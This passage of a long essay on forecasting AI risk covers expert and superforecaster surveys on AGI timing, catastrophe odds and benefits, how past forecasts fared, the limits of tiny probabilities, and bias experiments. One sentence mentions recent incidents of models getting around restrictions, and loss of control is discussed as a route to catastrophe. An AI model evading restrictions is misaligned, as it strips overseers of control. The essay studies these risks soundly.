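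Silver named the scale after the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each level means ten times as much shaking as the one below. If each level of technological impact were also ten times as large, Level 10 would contribute about 80% of the expected impact despite having only an 11% chance. Nobody has measured technologies in this way, so the tenfold step is only an illustration. It shows how experts could call electricity the most likely comparison and still have a fat-tailed view. The scale measures how much AI changes society, not whether the change is good or bad, so a panellist who chose Level 10 could be expecting either utopia or extinction.

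LEAP had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Individually, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

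In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts answered about six months before METR published its assessment of faster progress at Anthropic, so they couldn't have taken it into account.

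### Catastrophes and smaller disasters

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP used the same threshold for catastrophe as the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities that AI kills that many people within five years, given different rates of AI progress by 2030.

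| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In these forecasts, a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid, and one by 2030 is more than twelve times as likely. Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The numbers don't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies or countries, which could raise the risk by itself.

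The overall probability of a catastrophe depends on how likely rapid progress is, which the flawed scenario question can't establish. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats everything else as slow progress, the medians in the table imply a 3.6% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. More than half of that comes from the rapid-progress scenario.

The LEAP experts appear to be less pessimistic than the XPT's AI experts, whose median was 12% without assuming rapid progress. Recruitment is a plausible reason, because LEAP sought out prominent people in several fields, while the XPT's experts were willing to spend months discussing existential risk. The surveys were also four years apart and used different questions, so it is unclear how much recruitment mattered.

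If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. On that view, part of the risk that others attribute to war or disease counts as AI risk.

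Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 a single event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems.

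Together, the two sets of answers roughly indicate how fat a tail experts expect. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times as many as 50. Experts consider an event that kills that many by 2050 only 12 times less likely than the smaller event if progress is rapid, and 62 times less likely if it is slow. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, which has a fatter tail than most of those discussed earlier, any one event would be 16 million times less likely to kill at least 800 million people than to kill at least 50. The comparison is crude, because the smaller event can qualify through damage alone and the 62% estimate for it doesn't assume any particular rate of progress.

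Experts may believe the tail is extremely fat, or they may see a global catastrophe as a different kind of event with its own causes, such as a loss of control. A third possibility is that people find it hard to give very small probabilities as percentages. LEAP could help distinguish these explanations if its surveys included several intermediate death tolls, such as 10,000 and a million. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before one could kill 10% of humanity, much as Shah expects early failures to prompt correction.

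The same experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses are much less spread out. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 and gives a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion, a third more. Forecasters may tend to extend a trend when they have steady annual data, and no such data exist for global catastrophes.

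Experts also saw a risk of more concentrated political power. They gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. They thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

### Forecasts of the benefits

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares the same slow and rapid scenarios. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy would rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and to 95 in the rapid one.

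The median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Either would be a historic change, but even 10% is well below the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. Experts expected less change in developing economies. Some thought that AI and robots would remove the factory jobs through which poorer countries have traditionally become richer.

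The growth forecasts are surprisingly modest, given that the rapid scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at nearly everything by 2030. Someone could expect such AI and still forecast 5% growth if they believed, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that slow adoption or other bottlenecks would hold the economy back. Economists who expect AI to speed up its own development would probably find the forecast inconsistent with the scenario.

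Forecasters did not expect these gains to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The global average in the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none was above 6.1 in any scenario. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the average much. Some also expected AI to leave people without a sense of purpose.

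## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked. If surprising results happen more often than forecasters predicted, their forecasts had tails that were too thin. The record so far is much better on AI's abilities than on the harm it does.

### Forecasts from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

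| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

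Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures would put it at about 1 in 500. These odds exaggerate the failure, because all four results probably had the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than expected.

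Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times as much.

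A forecast can fail because it is centered on the wrong value, so these errors don't prove that the tails were too thin. The four AI errors were all in the same direction, which suggests that those forecasts were centered too low. But participants couldn't have known in advance that they would be too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen, and giving more probability to both tails would have helped in both cases.

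Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no disaster will score very well until one happens, so its success is weak evidence about how likely extreme outcomes are.

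### Forecasts for 2025

A later group did better on similar questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and social media followers, to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the results.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
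| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

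The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, although the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Forecasters were much further off on revenue. Many extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, though Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters already expected rapid progress. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. They also overestimated public concern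 about technology by a factor of about three.

People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people with shorter timelines. The accuracy of the short-timeline forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that HLMI is on track for 2030, though the AI Futures Project suggests that, naively, they imply this. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks the tests measure only a small part of what HLMI would need can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for HLMI.

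### A famous proof and the length of tasks

Two forecasts by the LEAP panel already look too cautious. In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Murphy and colleagues report a median answer of 60%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and another quarter above 81%. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

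A 60% forecast of something that happens isn't a failure, but the proof came surprisingly early, about a year after the report and some 14 years before the deadline. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year, and even an 81% chance works out to only about 10%. An expert who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance than that. However, LEAP didn't ask for yearly probabilities, so nobody knows how unlikely the panel thought such an early proof was.

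LEAP's other forecast was about software tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon is longer, because models succeed less often on longer tasks.

On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in its LEAP survey how long the longest 80% horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December. The median expert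 expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2028.

METR's next major update came in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it was 50%, as in METR's best-known results, the figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success. The multiples Faisal gives imply horizons of roughly five and eleven hours for models at Google and OpenAI, both above all three LEAP medians.

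Forecasters close to the data were also surprised, in both directions. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, the November figure is at the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised forecast.

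Such comparisons are rough because the measure has become less reliable. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its older tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but how long humans take on these is mostly estimated. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

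A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extended the early trend were based partly on this easier progress.

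The measure also covers mainly well-defined tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Naam calculated 80% horizons of only about nine minutes on tasks from Google's own work and 16 minutes on tasks from OpenAI's. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated AI's progress on tests more than its usefulness, although the revenue figures suggest that they also underestimated demand.

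### Surprising abilities and surprising harm

The surprises described so far are about what AI can do and what people will pay for it. Concluding from them that forecasts of catastrophe are also too low, as people often do, requires a further argument.

The AI Digest survey also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training to make such weapons. A higher rating means that a model could help someone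 do harm, even if no one has been harmed.

There is much less evidence about large-scale harm. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but almost nobody expected one by now. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should be only 50.1% confident in the superforecasters.

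Faster progress can still be a reason to raise an estimate of harm, since the LEAP experts considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid. Using their medians of 2% and 10%, a forecaster who raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30% should raise the overall estimate of catastrophe from 2.8% to 4.4%. This increase is substantial, but proportionally much smaller than the tripling of the chance of rapid progress.

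Forecasters might also change how much harm they expect from a given rate of progress. Someone who thought in 2022 that an AI able to win a mathematics gold medal would soon cause a disaster should now expect less harm from a given level of ability, because no such disaster followed. Someone who thought such a system would be easy to control might expect more harm after reading about recent incidents in which models got around restrictions. Forecasts of smaller disasters, like LEAP's question about a single event that kills at least 50 people, should eventually provide better evidence, because such events could happen often enough for forecasters to count them.

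### Whether accurate forecasters expect less danger

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between the XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to agree about the rest of the century, their long-range estimates would deserve extra weight.

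The test wasn't very powerful. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The questions did require some skill, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But they did little to separate the two sides, because an answer that both expected can't show which is right. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short run while disagreeing strongly about existential risk.

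The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results, but this is weak evidence for their higher estimates of extinction risk. The results largely reflect one surprise, and predicting how quickly models will learn mathematics is different from predicting whether people will keep control of them. The results are somewhat better evidence for the experts' forecasts of timing. Forecasters in the XPT also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts understood the pace of AI better should rise about ninefold, but if he doesn't, the odds will barely change.

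Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades in some fields, but it is unknown whether AI is one of them. Waiting 25 years to find out would do little to help people deciding policy now. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also list slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

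### Testing very small probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, and none of them happens. If the forecaster is right, this result was 90% likely. If each disaster really had a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten times the stated risk, the result was still 37% likely. Ruling out the higher figure at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 such forecasts without a disaster, and showing that 1 in 10,000 was too high would take about 30,000. The XPT had 172 questions in total, far fewer than either test would need.

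In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under the logarithmic score, which very heavily penalizes giving almost no chance to something that happens. It would take around a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

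The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, luck would affect them alike, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. About 1,000 of those would be for events with a true chance below 1%. A large tournament could perhaps manage that. But detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take around 100,000 forecasts of events rarer than that. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was lower still, at 1 in a million.

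*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, and that averages of their forecasts can have the same bias. An analyst can adjust for this by, for example, replacing 5% with 2% if events that people call 5% likely happen 2% of the time. This requires a record of how often the events happen, which doesn't exist for extinction. Morris adds that people often treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. Asking about extinction in a survey could therefore inflate the answers, though the college graduates who answered in odds gave extremely low odds.

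The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 plans, which Morris describes, included several ways to study the problem:

- Researchers could check whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other.
- They could ask about events in a simulated world, where the true probabilities are known.
- They could ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

One reader suggested telling people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8% chance of extinction from natural pandemics would be told that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise either number. When the institute reviewed the XPT's accuracy, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. Forecasting well in a simulated world would show only that a person handles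 small probabilities well, since it can't test what they know about AI.

Forecasters can usefully estimate small probabilities in some fields. According to Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, precise numbers improved geopolitical forecasts more than verbal phrases did, and the gains were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Unlike human extinction, mass atrocities have happened often enough for researchers to score the forecasts.

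### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works here. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids by combining thousands of observed small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They give little weight to a forecaster's good record on elections or wars, because they see no reason to expect skill at predicting those events to carry over.

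Their objection is partly about democracy. Restricting AI would impose large costs on some people, and they think a government owes those people an explanation that reasonable people couldn't simply reject. They accept forecasting as research and approve of forecasts about benchmarks or economic effects, which people can check. They don't claim that assigning probabilities to unique events is wrong in principle. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but someone can accept Bayesian reasoning and still doubt that anyone's starting probability should justify a law.

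Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push the estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a zero chance to an event that happens can never recover, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range.

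The argument about selection is strong, but the one about scoring is weaker. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote, the scoring rule rewards people for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who can't decide between 1% and 1 in 10,000 should therefore say about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range but is also the right number for calculating an expected loss. The heavy penalty for underestimating a risk also never applies to extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score.

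Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that good policies should help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers may interpret very differently. Hickman argues that numbers also let people follow changes in opinion. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while news reports pointed in both directions. The invasion began on 24 February. This forecast was useful, but satellite images and troop movements gave the forecasters far more evidence than anyone has about extinction.

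Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports stating forecasts as numbers. A sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000,000, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the sceptic had said only that extinction was very unlikely, though finding it doesn't show which number is wrong.

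Critics of forecasting also doubt that officials can use probability estimates well. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and his coauthors, Taleb and colleagues write that decision makers are usually badly equipped to handle probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a p(doom) about a thousand times lower.

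Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on developing AI, which they think would increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. Cheap precautions such as screening orders for synthetic DNA avoid most of this dispute because they are worthwhile under a wide range of estimates. The dispute matters more for a pause in AI development, which would have large downsides and whose value depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Governments have to decide whether to pause even if they decline to estimate that likelihood.

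## Experiments on imagined and reported scenarios

Nearly every estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a personal judgement, so it may depend on which futures the person making it finds easy to picture. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1970s in judgements about elections, sports and floods. More recently, a few researchers have tested whether news, arguments and stories about AI change what people expect from it.

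### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of its wins and losses.

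Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, but this did not increase the effect of imagining it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The events in both experiments were familiar and had a fair chance of happening, so the results don't show how much imagining extinction would change an estimate of one in a million.

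Ease of imagining is only part of the explanation. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe evidence that people believe more strongly in an imagined event from their own future when it fits what they know about their lives. If the same is true of public events, a vivid picture of an AI takeover may have little effect on someone who thinks the world always changes slowly.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

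Adding an event to a story can't make the story more probable, because one more thing has to happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the more detailed story more probable. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The geometric means were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake, although the first event includes the second.

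Professional forecasters made a larger error that July, when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended that year. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and the second group's estimate was more than three times the first group's. AI researchers made a similar error in the 2023 ESPAI survey, where those whose question named loss of control as the cause of extinction or disempowerment gave higher answers than those whose question did not.

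None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman therefore also asked people to compare the two possibilities directly. Their best-known question describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same mistake on a version with rating scales. Physicians who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made it 91% of the time, so expert knowledge of a subject does little to prevent the mistake.

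People make the error more often when the details seem causally linked. In another question, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the error.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every case. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,032 people online and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). Different people answered each question, and the average answer was 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers who are feminists. The effect did not appear for James, a rebellious craftsman from a bohemian family. People thought about 18 in 100 men like him would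 be Republicans and 15 would be Republicans and artists. The study didn't repeat the questions about floods and diplomacy, which are closer to forecasts of AGI.

Paying people for correct answers helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. If 15% of people would answer correctly without payment, about 20% would with it.

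Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and for showing that something could happen, but that using them as the main way to set probabilities "can be highly misleading". A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and people can underestimate the chance of an outcome that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose ten independent routes could lead to a disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Someone who has read a gripping story about one route might give that route a 3% chance, three times the true figure, and still underestimate the total chance of disaster by a factor of three because they never thought of the other nine.

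*Visual imagery skills and risk attitude* quotes an earlier warning by the same two psychologists, from 1973. Vivid descriptions of difficulties can make an expedition seem extremely dangerous, while people may "grossly" underestimate a risk if its dangers are hard to conceive of. The same biases could affect expectations of good or ordinary outcomes. A detailed account of how AI cures most diseases, or of how slow adoption keeps life much as it is, may seem more probable than it should. Splitting such an account into many steps can instead make it seem too improbable, as in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy.

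### Learning about rare events from experience

People usually learn about risks either from a description, such as the leaflet in a box of medicine, or from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that these two ways of learning can lead to very different choices. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are.

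In earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, people showed the second pattern for both losses and gains, choosing as if the rare result hardly mattered. When they chose repeatedly between losing 3 units for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, they took the gamble 60% of the time, although its average loss was slightly larger. When the same amounts were gains, they took the gamble only 28% of the time, although its average gain was slightly larger.

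Part of this effect may be due to luck in what people see. Someone who tries a gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing a result that occurs one time in ten. Fox and Hadar raised this objection in 2006. Barron and Ursino discuss it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) and argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error.

Everyday experience may affect how people think about the risk of extinction, even though nobody can learn that risk from experience. A person who has used chatbots for four years without seeing a global catastrophe has only weak evidence that the risk is small. Such experience could still make people too relaxed about extreme outcomes, while reading about them could have the opposite effect. But the experiments measured choices rather than stated probabilities, and someone could give a reasonable number for p(doom) and still act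 as if it were zero.

### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI news. The University of Zurich researchers tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

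The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. The first two rows use a scale from 1 to 5 and the last two a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | First result (February or May) | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 | +0.12 |
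| How significant immediate harms would be | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 below them are statistically significant. The effects in the first row are modest. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest did not change their answers. The evidence was also weaker when Hoes and Gilardi asked about existential harms on a ten-point scale. The fall of 0.42 is the only hint of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

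In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. But they rated both kinds of harm as about equally significant if they occurred, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. The rating scale may explain this, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 has only two points left to show how much worse extinction would be. Ratings like these can't be used to calculate an expected loss.

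The question about capability was also ambiguous. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone can believe AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the headlines still had their clearest effect on answers to the ambiguous question.

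These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individual readers forget about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that the results leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government with one AI bill to pass may have to choose between addressing extinction risk and present harms, even though a survey respondent can worry about both equally.

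### Nearer dates and stranger machines

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read nothing about dates. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job losses or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

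Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the text with the date 2060 significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because they found the nearer dates hard to believe. That explanation is plausible but untested. A significant result for one text also doesn't by itself show that it raised worry more than the others did. The experiment concerned unemployment, which is far from the most extreme outcomes. It is relevant here mainly because people can read different forecasts of AI's timing without changing how bad they expect the results to be.

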